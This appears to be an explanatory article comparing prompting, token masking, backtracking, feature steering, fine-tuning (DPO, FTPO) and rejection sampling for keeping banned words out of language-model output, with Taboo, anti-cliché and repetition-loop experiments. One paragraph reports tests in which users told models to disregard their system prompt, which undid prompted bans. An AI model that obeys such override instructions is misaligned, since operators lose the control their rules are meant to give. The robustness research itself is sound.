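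Answer length explains part of the drop in pass rate with reasoning. Senthil Kumar placed the comma ban in a group of rules that depend on exact local form, and reasoning lowered that group's pass rate by 8.5 points. Among answers of similar length, the drop was about 2 points. Taboo's 30-word limit keeps answers short in every condition, which may partly explain why reasoning did so well there.

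An earlier paper, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. In the paper's examples, reasoning helped models omit final punctuation or use a rare letter the required number of times, but it also led them to add explanations that broke a rule, for example by using commas when the prompt banned them. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can check a short answer against an explicit list, and Taboo comes close to this case.

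### Whether anyone could guess the word

Compliance is only half of the game. Candussio and colleagues had both models guess the target from each description, and counted how often it was among a judge's ten best guesses. For Gemma's descriptions, the results were:

| Condition | Gemma as guesser | gpt-oss-20b as guesser |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Ban in the prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
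| Masking by word stem | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The ban in the prompt more than halved the guessing rate. The researchers call the prompted descriptions sparse, and a similar loss occurs with much milder rules. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that banning a single punctuation mark or common word made the answers of instruction-tuned models 14% to 48% less comprehensive. A model that obeys a ban in its prompt may leave out more than the ban requires, whereas a mask has no effect on the description until a forbidden word comes up.

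Gemma guessed the target word almost as often from steered descriptions as from unrestricted ones. One explanation is that steering weakened only one feature per word and left the word's other associations intact. A simpler explanation is that 43% of the steered descriptions still contained a forbidden word or a word related to one, and those words make the best clues.

Players need descriptions that are both legal and guessable. The paper doesn't report how many were both, but its figures set limits. With masking, 17.5% of descriptions were guessable and only 1.5% broke a rule, so at least 16.0% were both. With prompting, at most 11.3% were both. Masking therefore beat prompting for Gemma, but the gap could be as small as nine cards out of 194, which could be chance. With steering, the share could be anywhere from zero to 21.1%.

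The machine guessers are a weak test of the descriptions. When gpt-oss-20b wrote without reasoning under the mask, 34 of its descriptions contained the target word, yet neither judge's first guess was right for any card. The judges may have excluded words that appeared in the description, since a clue normally doesn't contain its answer. They also did poorly with descriptions written by people. Gemma's top ten guesses included the target for 25% of the descriptions people wrote after some thought, while other people guessed 85% of those.

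The ranking was different with human guessers, who identified 38.1% of the targets from descriptions written under the decoding rules, 31.0% from steered ones and 23.4% from prompted ones. These percentages match 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64 descriptions, so the differences are uncertain. The groups also mix models, since gpt-oss-20b wrote some of the descriptions under the decoding rules and Gemma wrote all the steered ones. Prompting came last with the human guessers and with both machine guessers of Gemma's descriptions, so its last place is more credible than the order of the other two.

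People's descriptions were much easier to guess than the models', but people were not clearly better at following the ban. When people described words aloud without preparation, others guessed 95% of the words, helped by the describers' chance to add clues as they went. Only 82.1% of these descriptions avoided both the forbidden words and related words. With time to think, people complied in 97.5% of descriptions, and others guessed 85% of the words. Gemma complied in 91.2% of descriptions when given the ban in a prompt, which is between the two human rates.

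Some of that gap has little to do with the ban. Annotators marked 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate, including two by Gemma for *semolino* (semolina). Gemma described it as a small, hard bump on the skin under steering, and as a small, salty drop of liquid under a decoding rule. Both descriptions include the small size but miss that semolina is a food. A model with four billion weights may not have learned the Italian word well enough to describe it properly under any method of enforcing the ban.

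### How far the steering result generalizes

The weak result for steering may be due more to the chosen features than to steering itself. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a word in the input from features that make the model write it. In two Gemma 2 models, they found that the same feature rarely did both. When they amplified one feature that responded to the word "primary", the model began repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary" instead of writing it.

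Candussio and colleagues chose each feature, at layer 29 of 34, because it was active when the model read the forbidden word. But Arad and colleagues found that features in the last third of the network mostly reflect what the model is about to write, not the input that activates them. The feature for *caspita* might therefore promote whatever usually follows *caspita*, in which case suppressing it would not affect the word itself. Gemma 3 could differ from Gemma 2 here, but checking each feature's effect on the output would have shown whether it promoted the forbidden word.

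Using a single feature also limits steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) points out that autoencoders often split one concept across several features, and reports that including the related ones can improve steering. If *caspita* has separate features for its use as an exclamation and for its spelling, the other can still promote the word after the first is weakened.

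Better feature selection helps, at least when the aim is to bring a concept into the text. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept, Arad and colleagues raised the score at one layer from 0.293 to 0.546 by discarding features with little effect on the output, but prompting scored 1.075. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled forum posts to match features to topics. Their results came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but were also worse than prompting. They call feature steering "controlled damage", which fits the language switching in Taboo.

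Prompting also beat steering at suppressing concepts. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector for each concept instead of taking one from an autoencoder, then applied it in reverse. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, prompting scored 1.297 and the vector 1.035 on a similar scale from 0 to 2. In one with 27 billion, the scores were 1.258 and 1.031. Poor feature selection therefore can't be the only reason that prompting did better in Taboo.

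The ranking of decoding rules may depend more on model size. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's preferred token at the start of every word while it solved school mathematics problems. The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, still solved 6% of the problems it had solved without the block, and the version with 32 billion weights still solved 93% of those it had solved. This block is much harsher than a ban on a few words, but the result suggests that a larger model would more often find a good paraphrase where Gemma-3-4B gives a vague or wrong description. Larger models may also follow the prompt better, so masking would not necessarily improve relative to prompting.

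A language model's user may also want the ban to fail, which no player in Taboo does. Wu, Yu and their co-authors tested 20 formatting and wording rules against users who told the model to disregard its system prompt. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a ban placed before the user's message scored 0.427 and the steering vector scored 0.870. In the larger model, the prompt scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734. The prompt did worse there because a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to ignore the ban. The vector acts on the model's internal state, so the user has no written rule to override.

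## Thousands of banned phrases: sampling compared with fine-tuning

A Taboo card bans a handful of words for one short answer, but removing the clichés of machine-written prose requires a far longer list that applies to everything the model writes. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) automatically built such lists, with up to 8,000 words and phrases. They enforced the same lists in two ways, by backtracking while the model wrote and by fine-tuning it on examples that the backtracking had produced. The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 has the same headline results.

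### Measuring overuse against human text

Paech and colleagues call overused language "slop". To find it, they compare how often a pattern p appears in a model's output and in human writing:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

A ratio of 10 means the model uses the pattern ten times as often as people do. The model's text came from 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit. For phrases, the human text was a mix of Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg. The program drops function words before it counts phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" covers "her heart hammered against her ribs".

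In Gemma-3-12B, that phrase had a ratio of 1,192, "shimmered" had a ratio of 2,882, and the name "Elara" had a ratio of 85,513. Very large ratios mostly occur for words that people rarely use. If a name appeared once per 100 million words of human text, a ratio of 85,513 would mean one mention per 1,170 words of model output, or about one per story.

The ratios for single words are probably too high because the model was writing fiction, while the human baseline came from wordfreq, a library of word frequencies from many kinds of text. Most novels would also seem to overuse a word like "stammered", which had a ratio of 2,043, when compared with that baseline.

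With the published settings, a list of 2,000 patterns contains 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. Of these, 480 never occur in the human text, so they have no ratio and the program selects them under a separate quota. Many entries recur across models. "Flickered", for example, was among the 120 most overused words in 98.5% of the 67 models tested. But the full lists differ between model families, so Paech and colleagues make a new one for each model.

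### From masking to backtracking

Token masking is the simplest way to enforce a list of banned phrases, but it fails quickly at this scale. If the list contains "catatonic", which a model writes as the tokens "cat" and "atonic", masking "cat" also blocks the word "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. Similarly, masking the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" removes the word "voice" from the whole story. The program could instead block "atonic" whenever it would follow "cat", but by then the text already contains "cat" and the model has to finish some other word that begins with it.

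The Antislop sampler avoids both problems by backtracking, as in the Taboo experiment, but it handles the return to a banned pattern's first token differently:

1. The program lowers that token's probability at that position instead of always blocking it.
2. It discards very unlikely alternatives and draws again. The filter, called min-p, keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.
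3. If the same token comes up again, the program lets it stand and ignores the pattern at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

Because the program matches text rather than tokens, it can also ban sentence patterns. Paech and colleagues wrote regular expressions, which are search patterns with variable parts, for constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y". With these, a small Qwen3 model stopped producing that construction entirely. A mask could not do this because the construction consists of ordinary words.

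The penalty in step 1 is adjustable. For a ban strength s between 0 and 1,

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "Tapestry" and 0.0005 to the runner-up, "Mural". The min-p fraction is 0.1. Their example uses s = 0.2, and the other rows use the same formula, counting only these two words.

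| Ban strength s | New value for "Tapestry" | Survives min-p | Chance of "Tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | "Tapestry" only | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | both | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | both | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0.000000000099 | "Mural" only | 0% |

At a setting of 0.2, "Mural" has only 5% of the value of "Tapestry" and is excluded, so the banned word stays in an essay where the word is necessary. At 1.0, the ban is effectively absolute, and the essay is about the art of murals instead.

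Paech and colleagues tested the soft ban by asking for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrase in these stories but still removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories. An explicit request must therefore usually make the alternatives even less likely than "Mural" is here. A soft ban suits clichés but would protect a secret poorly, because a user could get the forbidden text by asking for it.

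Backtracking is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, the sampler cut tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 times and 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, and few users would need 8,000 bans. Their faster implementation requests text in chunks and checks for violations only after each chunk arrives, so it often generates and discards several unnecessary tokens.

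### Penalizing tokens in training

Fine-tuning moves the cost from every response to a single training run. The idea of training a model directly against particular tokens goes back to Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. To the ordinary training loss, unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each unwanted token c:

L_UL = −Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

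The penalty is 2.30 if the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Welleck and colleagues used this penalty to reduce repetition. They first penalized tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, then let the model write and penalized tokens in any sequence it repeated. Under greedy decoding, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

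Penalizing a phrase doesn't specify what should replace it. With a softmax, a training step that only pushes one token down raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets stronger as the penalized output becomes less likely. The risk in penalizing a list of clichés is that the model replaces its most likely phrase with its second most likely one. Welleck and colleagues reduced this risk by continuing to train on the real next token alongside the penalty.

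Preference training names a replacement. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, each example has a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response has become, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The loss falls as the first rises relative to the second. At the start both logarithms are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

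The setting β determines how soon the training updates shrink. DPO weights each example by how far the model is from ranking the pair correctly, starting at 0.5. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.1 once training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 9. With β = 0.1, a common setting and the one Paech and colleagues used, the ratio must grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, before the weight falls that far. Training therefore keeps raising the ratio long after the model has stopped producing the banned word.

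Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, it can also improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports cases in which the lost probability went to responses with the opposite meaning, and attributes the problem to pairs whose two responses are too similar. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the squeezing effect in DPO too, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely.

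### Final token preference optimization

Paech and colleagues designed final token preference optimization (FTPO) to change as little as possible apart from the banned pattern. Each training example is a triple:

- a prompt with the model's unfinished response, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- one rejected token, here "Elara"
- several chosen tokens, here "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

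The sampler produces these triples as a by-product. Each time it backtracks, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned pattern and the alternatives that passed the min-p filter, so nobody has to write or label examples. Recording the context also helps protect allowed words that begin with the same token. If the model was about to write the banned word "catatonic", the example teaches it to avoid "cat" after that particular text, though the effect can still spread to similar contexts.

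The loss has three terms. Let y be a logit in the model being trained, y_ref the same logit before training, r the rejected token, and Δ_c = y[c] − y[r] the lead of a chosen token c over it. The first term is

L_pref = Σ_c w_c log(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ_c w_c

where m is a margin, set to 2 by default. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If "Elara" leads "Nadia" by 3, then Δ_c is −3, the weight is 1 and the penalty is about 5. When "Nadia" leads by 1, the weight is 0.5. Once "Nadia" leads by 2, the weight is 0 and this pair stops contributing to the first term, whereas DPO would continue.

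The second term covers the chosen and rejected tokens, which form the set T:

L_target = (1/|T|) Σ_j max(|y[j] − y_ref[j]| − τ, 0)²

These logits can move freely by up to τ, which is 0.5 in the published settings. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The third term covers the set N of all other tokens in the vocabulary and has no free zone:

L_nontarget = (1/|N|) Σ_j (y[j] − y_ref[j])²

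The total loss is L_pref + 0.05 × L_target + 0.4 × L_nontarget.

Many training methods limit how much a model changes by penalizing changes in its probabilities. FTPO penalizes changes in logits instead, because probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose "Elara" has a probability of 0.90 and "Nadia" and "and" have 0.05 each. If training lowers only Elara's logit until its probability is 0.10, the other two rise to 0.45 each, although their logits have not changed. A penalty on probabilities would push down the logit of "and" to counter this rise, whereas a penalty on logits would not.

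When the chosen and rejected responses in DPO are single tokens after the same text, the softmax denominators cancel and the loss depends only on the logits of those two tokens. All the other logits can drift as the weights change without affecting the loss.

Paech and colleagues checked the safeguards by weakening them one at a time:

| FTPO setting | Writing quality | Patterns removed | Average change in rejected logit |
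|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | −3.93 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.6 | 98.2% | −7.02 |
| No penalty on target logits | 39.7 | 94.5% | −8.31 |
| Eight times the penalty on target logits | 69.7 | 55.9% | −1.50 |

With the larger margin, the model collapsed into repeating single words. Without the penalty on target logits, even the chosen tokens' logits fell by an average of 2.91, although training was meant to put those tokens ahead of the rejected ones. The table also shows that FTPO could remove nearly all the banned patterns only by ruining the model.

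### Four methods on the same lists

The main experiment compared masking, backtracking, DPO and FTPO on Gemma-3-12B. DPO used the same single-token examples as FTPO, with one chosen token in each. Suppression is the drop in the frequency of banned patterns compared with the original model. GPT-5 scored writing quality from 0 to 100. Diversity combines several measures of how varied the vocabulary is, scaled so that the original model scores 100. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

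| Method | Patterns | Suppression | Writing quality | Diversity | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
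| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 86.4% | 57.1% |
| Backtracking | 2,000 to 8,000 | 100% | above 67.8 | | | |
| Masking | 8,000 | | 28 | | | |

Paech and colleagues describe masking as unusable from 2,000 patterns on. They report GSM8K and MMLU only for the fine-tuned models.

FTPO removed more banned patterns than DPO with every list and did less damage by every measure. The difference in damage was largest in a test of stories of about 30,000 tokens, where the original model scored 51.3. With the 8,000-pattern list, the model scored 52.3 after FTPO and 26.9 after DPO.

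The headline claim that FTPO maintains or improves performance is slightly overstated, since MMLU fell by 3.1 points with the shortest list. Oddly, the longest list did the least harm on MMLU under both methods, so the number of bans can't be the main cause of the declines, and some of the differences may be noise.

The comparison may also have been unfair to DPO. Both methods trained until the model favoured the chosen token in 85% of examples. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO began to damage the writing badly after about 40%, so training to 85% took it well past that point. When Paech and colleagues raised β to 1.0, DPO lost less than 1% of its output quality, as the earlier calculation with β would suggest, but it removed only 74.7% of banned patterns. FTPO removed 94.4% with the same data and a similarly small loss, so in this fairer comparison its advantage was in suppression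 and no longer in quality.

In Mistral-Small, FTPO removed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns with no loss of writing quality. Suppression reached just 66.4% in Llama-3.3-70B, where the researchers changed only the final matrix, which produces the logits, because the model tended to become repetitive during training.

### What the judges measure

GPT-5 gave the quality scores in the main test, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them for the long stories. Paech and colleagues leave a check by human readers to future work. GPT-5 rated each story on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. These criteria work well for detecting when a model's writing has started to break down, but less well for judging whether a story is better without "Elara". A judge model with the same habits as the writing model may also not mark stories down for clichés.

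The finding that DPO damaged the model rests on diversity and mathematics scores that programs calculated, but the claim that backtracking improved the writing depends on the judges. In the Taboo experiment, people and models ranked the same methods differently. Human evaluators can also disagree with each other. Welleck and colleagues asked people to compare their best model with an ordinary one that used top-p sampling. Researchers in the field preferred the new model in 83% of comparisons, but crowdworkers preferred it in only 59%, and their preference was not statistically significant.

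### Why the trained model still breaks the ban

The sampler checks the finished text and removes any banned phrases it finds. Fine-tuning only makes those phrases less likely, without checking the output, and FTPO stops lowering their probability fairly early to protect the rest of the model.

A banned token keeps some probability even when the chosen tokens reach the margin, because a lead of 2 in logits makes each of them only e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the banned one. If four chosen names each have exactly that lead and no other token is possible, "Elara" still has a probability of 1/(1 + 4 × 7.4), or 3.3%. With only one chosen name, it would have 12%. When training stopped in the main experiment, the chosen token was still less likely than the banned one in about 15% of examples.

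Longer training doesn't close the gap. In the test of the safeguards, the default run continued until the chosen token was ahead in 95% of examples, but it removed only 84.5% of banned patterns. New stories contain situations that the examples didn't cover. The examples also train the model only on the first token of a pattern, so if it does write "cat" where "catatonic" would fit, the training hasn't made "atonic" less likely to follow.

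FTPO's suppression may have fallen from 92.4% to 83.4% as the list grew because there were fewer training examples per pattern. The published settings for 2,000 patterns allow at most 12,000 training examples, an average of six per pattern. If the same limit applied to 8,000 patterns, the average was at most 1.5.

Even after fine-tuning suppresses 90% of banned patterns, far more than 10% of stories may still contain one. If stories averaged 20 banned patterns before training, they would average two afterwards, and about 86% of stories would have at least one if the patterns were distributed at random. This hardly matters for clichés, since people write "flickered" too. When a single violation matters, an operator could run the sampler on the fine-tuned model. The sampler would have to backtrack far less often because the model would produce fewer banned patterns.

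### New favourites

A suppression rate covers only the patterns on the ban list, so it can't show whether new ones have replaced them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, looked for such replacements in 44,782 stories by 20 models, including a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. In that model's stories, the names on its ban list became rare, but other names became common in their place.

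Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the problem more fully for bans in the prompt. Their main metric is the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, have the same name. It averaged 7.3% without a ban and 1.6% when the prompt banned the model's 20 most frequent names. Most of the remaining repetition came from names that had become common under the ban. Gemma now often used "Hemlock", and "Fitzwilliam" became the most common name in the FTPO version. They compare this to squeezing a balloon, although the probability of a shared name still fell by more than three quarters.

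The names that replaced the originals under the prompt ban were often stranger. The share of characters in English stories with a first name from official US records fell from 52% to 20%. Counting names across stories and rejecting any that became too frequent worked better. The strictest version of this method reduced the probability of a shared name to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the records, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens.

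After the first round of bans, the Antislop software can also recalculate which patterns are overused and add new ones to the list. However, the published settings for 2,000 patterns set the number of additions in later rounds to zero. Vocabulary diversity fell by at most 5% under FTPO, which suggests that few new overused phrases replaced the banned ones, but a handful of newly overused names would barely affect such a broad measure.

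### Repetition loops

Liquid AI has since used FTPO to train models out of a kind of repetition that no fixed list of phrases could cover. Small models that reason at length sometimes write a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider" and then repeat it until they reach their length limit. Liquid AI's July 2026 post, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, described the method, called Antidoom. Samuel Paech, who wrote the post, was also lead author on the Antislop paper, so the post isn't an independent test of FTPO.

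The program first has the model answer hard mathematics and coding questions, then looks for passages of at least 60 characters that occur at least four times. The rejected token is the one that starts the first repetition, and the chosen tokens are up to 20 plausible alternatives at that point. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B model, the most common rejected token was "the", at 11% of cases, followed by "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". Masking "the" would make no sense, and even FTPO could do harm if "the" and "Wait" dominated the training, so the company limits how often each token appears in the examples.

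After training, the share of responses with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in the LFM model and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. A program counted the loops, so these figures don't rely on a model's judgement. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. Liquid AI attributes the improvement in its own model entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training taught no mathematics or programming. Comparing scores only on questions that had never caused a loop would test that explanation.

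Liquid AI usually stopped training when the chosen tokens were ahead in 35% of examples, because longer training tended to create new loops. The Antislop experiments on clichés could safely continue to 85%. Even a successful first round could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere, which a second round then targeted.

Decoding rules can also prevent loops. *LZ Penalty* (Ginart et al., 2026) lowers the probability of text that a compression algorithm could predict from what the model has already written. With this penalty, open reasoning models produced no loops under greedy decoding and lost no ability, while loop rates under two standard repetition penalties reached 4% of responses or more. The penalty needs no training, but it must run during every response, whereas a model trained with Antidoom needs no special decoding program.

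## Guaranteeing that forbidden text never appears

Fine-tuning with FTPO makes banned phrases rare, but some strings, such as a customer's card number, must never appear. Guaranteeing this requires a program that checks the model's output. Blocking the forbidden text is easy, since a program that always prints "OK" would do it, but blocking it while changing as little else as possible is much harder.

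### The ideal distribution

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, put both requirements into one formula. Let a(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and let b(y) be 1 if the rule permits y and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal distribution is

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z, where Z = Σ_y a(y) b(y)

Z is the probability that the model produces permitted text without intervention, or one minus its violation rate. Forbidden texts get a probability of zero, and dividing by Z raises the probability of every permitted text by the same factor. If Z is 0.5, each permitted text becomes twice as likely.

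Equal scaling preserves the odds between permitted texts. Suppose the model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as that they were first cultivated in Africa. If the rule permits both sentences, the ratio under g is still 100.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, of all the distributions that never produce forbidden text, g departs least from the original model. They measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

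KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

This is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows as p puts more probability on texts that are unlikely under q. For g and the original model it equals −log Z, so a ban requires almost no change if the original model rarely produces the forbidden text.

### Drawing until a text passes

Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution. A program has the model write complete texts until one follows the rule, and keeps that one. The probability that the k-th draft is the first to pass and is the text y is (1 − Z)^(k−1) a(y) b(y). Summing over k gives a(y) b(y)/Z = g(y). The program needs 1/Z drafts on average.

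Rejection sampling often takes little compute for short answers. If every prompt had the average violation rate that Rana measured, it would need an average of 1.05 drafts at low semantic pressure (5% violations) and 1.8 at high pressure (44%). But a prompt that fails 99% of the time needs 100 drafts on average, and if a top-p filter leaves only the forbidden word, the loop never ends. The loop also never ends under greedy decoding if the first draft is rejected, because every later draft is identical.

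Longer texts take more drafts to get one without forbidden text. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each token has a chance p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens needs about 1/(1 − p)^d drafts. With p at 1%, that means 2.7 drafts for 100 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. Under a ban, GPT-4.1 used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words. If the dashes fell at random, it would need about 47 drafts to produce one 1,000-word essay without any.

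The program can abandon a draft at the first violation, which saves some computation. But it can't safely show the user any of the text until the whole draft has passed.

### Why masking misses the target

Masking needs only one draft, but it generally doesn't produce g. Suppose a text can begin with either of two permitted tokens, A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The model writes something forbidden 99% of the time after A, but never after B.

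| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Masking | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ideal distribution | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Of the model's outputs, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 start with A and comply, while 0.1 start with B and comply. Z is therefore 0.109, and A's share under g is 0.009/0.109, or about 0.08. A mask acts only when the forbidden continuation would come next, and by then the text already begins with A. The model then has to produce a compliant continuation, which it would otherwise have done only 1% of the time.

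The same thing happens in ordinary sentences. Kim and colleagues imagine a ban on "malaria" and a text that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". Because this opening usually leads to the forbidden word, g makes it less likely from the start. A mask leaves the opening as likely as before, and the model then has to finish the sentence another way.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for choosing each token under g. If h is the probability that the finished text will comply, given what the model has written so far, then

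p_g(v) = p(v) × h(text + v) / h(text)

For A, this is 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, which again gives about 0.08. A program can only estimate h for a large language model, because h depends on every possible continuation.

One way to estimate h is to replace the language model with a simpler one for which the sum is possible. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model, an older kind of sequence model, to estimate how likely a permitted ending is. It also describes a method that masks every token that cannot lead to a permitted text within the length limit. Masking wouldn't help in the example, since A can still lead to a permitted text.

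The distortion from masking depends on how much probability the mask removes. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures this with α, the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. Each masked step adds −log α to the divergence from the original model, so a step adds 0.01 when α is 0.99 and 4.6 when α is 0.01. In the example, masking diverges from the original model by 4.1 on average, compared with 2.2 for the ideal distribution. A ban on a rare word leaves α close to 1 at nearly every step, so masking causes little distortion.

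Constraining a model's output can improve its answers even when it distorts the distribution. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, constraints generally improve performance because they remove invalid answers. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), however, found that constraints led to less likely programs and fewer correct ones when the checker wrongly rejected some valid code. These findings are compatible, because the effect of masking depends on whether it removes only bad outputs or also forces the model away from good ones.

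### What training alone cannot guarantee

Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make a forbidden text very unlikely but can't eliminate it. A model could be trained to learn g and write from it directly, to avoid the choice between slow drafts and distorted text, but a softmax over finite logits would still give every token a probability above zero.

Their main theorem goes further, showing that if P ≠ NP, there are a fast language model a and a fast filter b for which no fast token-by-token model has the distribution g. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the text's length, and ordinary language models are fast in this sense. The proof also covers models that can give tokens a probability of zero.

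The proof uses logic puzzles in which the goal is to make a formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Checking a proposed solution is fast. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no fast method can always tell whether a solution exists.

Suppose the model a writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and b permits the text only if the solution works. Every text under g then begins with a solvable puzzle. If a fast token-by-token model had this distribution, anyone could use it to find out quickly whether a puzzle had a solution, by checking whether the puzzle's probability was above zero. This contradicts the assumption.

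The theorem rules out a method that works for every model and every filter, but an exact method for banning a single word may still be possible. Kim and colleagues say only that they know of no such method for neural models. An exact method does exist for n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the single most probable permitted text is, in general, at least as hard as the logic puzzles, even when the rule only lists the permitted tokens for each position.

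### GUARD: train first, then reject

Kim and colleagues propose GUARD, which combines training with rejection sampling. They train a second model a′ to approximate g, then sample texts from a′ until one passes the filter. The filter guarantees that the output contains no forbidden text, and the training reduces the number of samples needed.

The drawback is that the accepted texts follow a new distribution g′, which is proportional to a′(y) b(y) and may differ from g. A second theorem relates this distortion to the cost:

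KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log AR

AR is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts from a′ that pass. The terms on the right are the distortion KL(g‖g′) and the inefficiency −log AR. Neither can be negative, so bringing a′ closer to g lowers the upper limit on both.

To train a′, they sampled texts from the current version of the model and adjusted its weights to make permitted texts more likely, in proportion to their probability under g. The original model almost never followed the rule without a prompt describing it, so they started with texts generated using such a prompt. As the model improved, more of its texts followed the rule and could be used as training examples.

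Both tests required certain content instead of forbidding it. In one, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". The original model did so in 0.23% of drafts and the trained model in 41.6%. In the other, a version of GPT-2 had to continue stories with a sad opening so that a classifier rated the last sentence as very joyful. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

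In the "amazing" test, the distortion was 0.633. A simple program used for comparison let the model write freely and added "amazing" as the last token if the word hadn't appeared. Its output always satisfied the rule, but its divergence from g was 6.06. The unmodified model's divergence was −log 0.0023, or 6.07, so forcing the word in at the end brought the output hardly any closer to the ideal.

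Prompting followed by rejection was also fast and needed no training, but it produced texts that were more alike. On a measure of shared two-word sequences, where lower means more varied, the ideal distribution scored 0.315, the trained model 0.342 and the prompted model 0.438. The prompted model also tended to use "amazing" near the beginning. Rejection sampling can't restore the lost variety, because it only selects from the prompted model's drafts.

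Training is most worthwhile when the model rarely complies without it. The "amazing" test used 800,000 drafts for training and saved about 433 drafts per accepted text, so it would recover those drafts after about 1,850 texts, ignoring the compute used to update the weights. For a ban that the model breaks 44% of the time, training could save at most 0.8 drafts per text, and recovering 800,000 drafts would take about a million texts. A new ban would also need new training.

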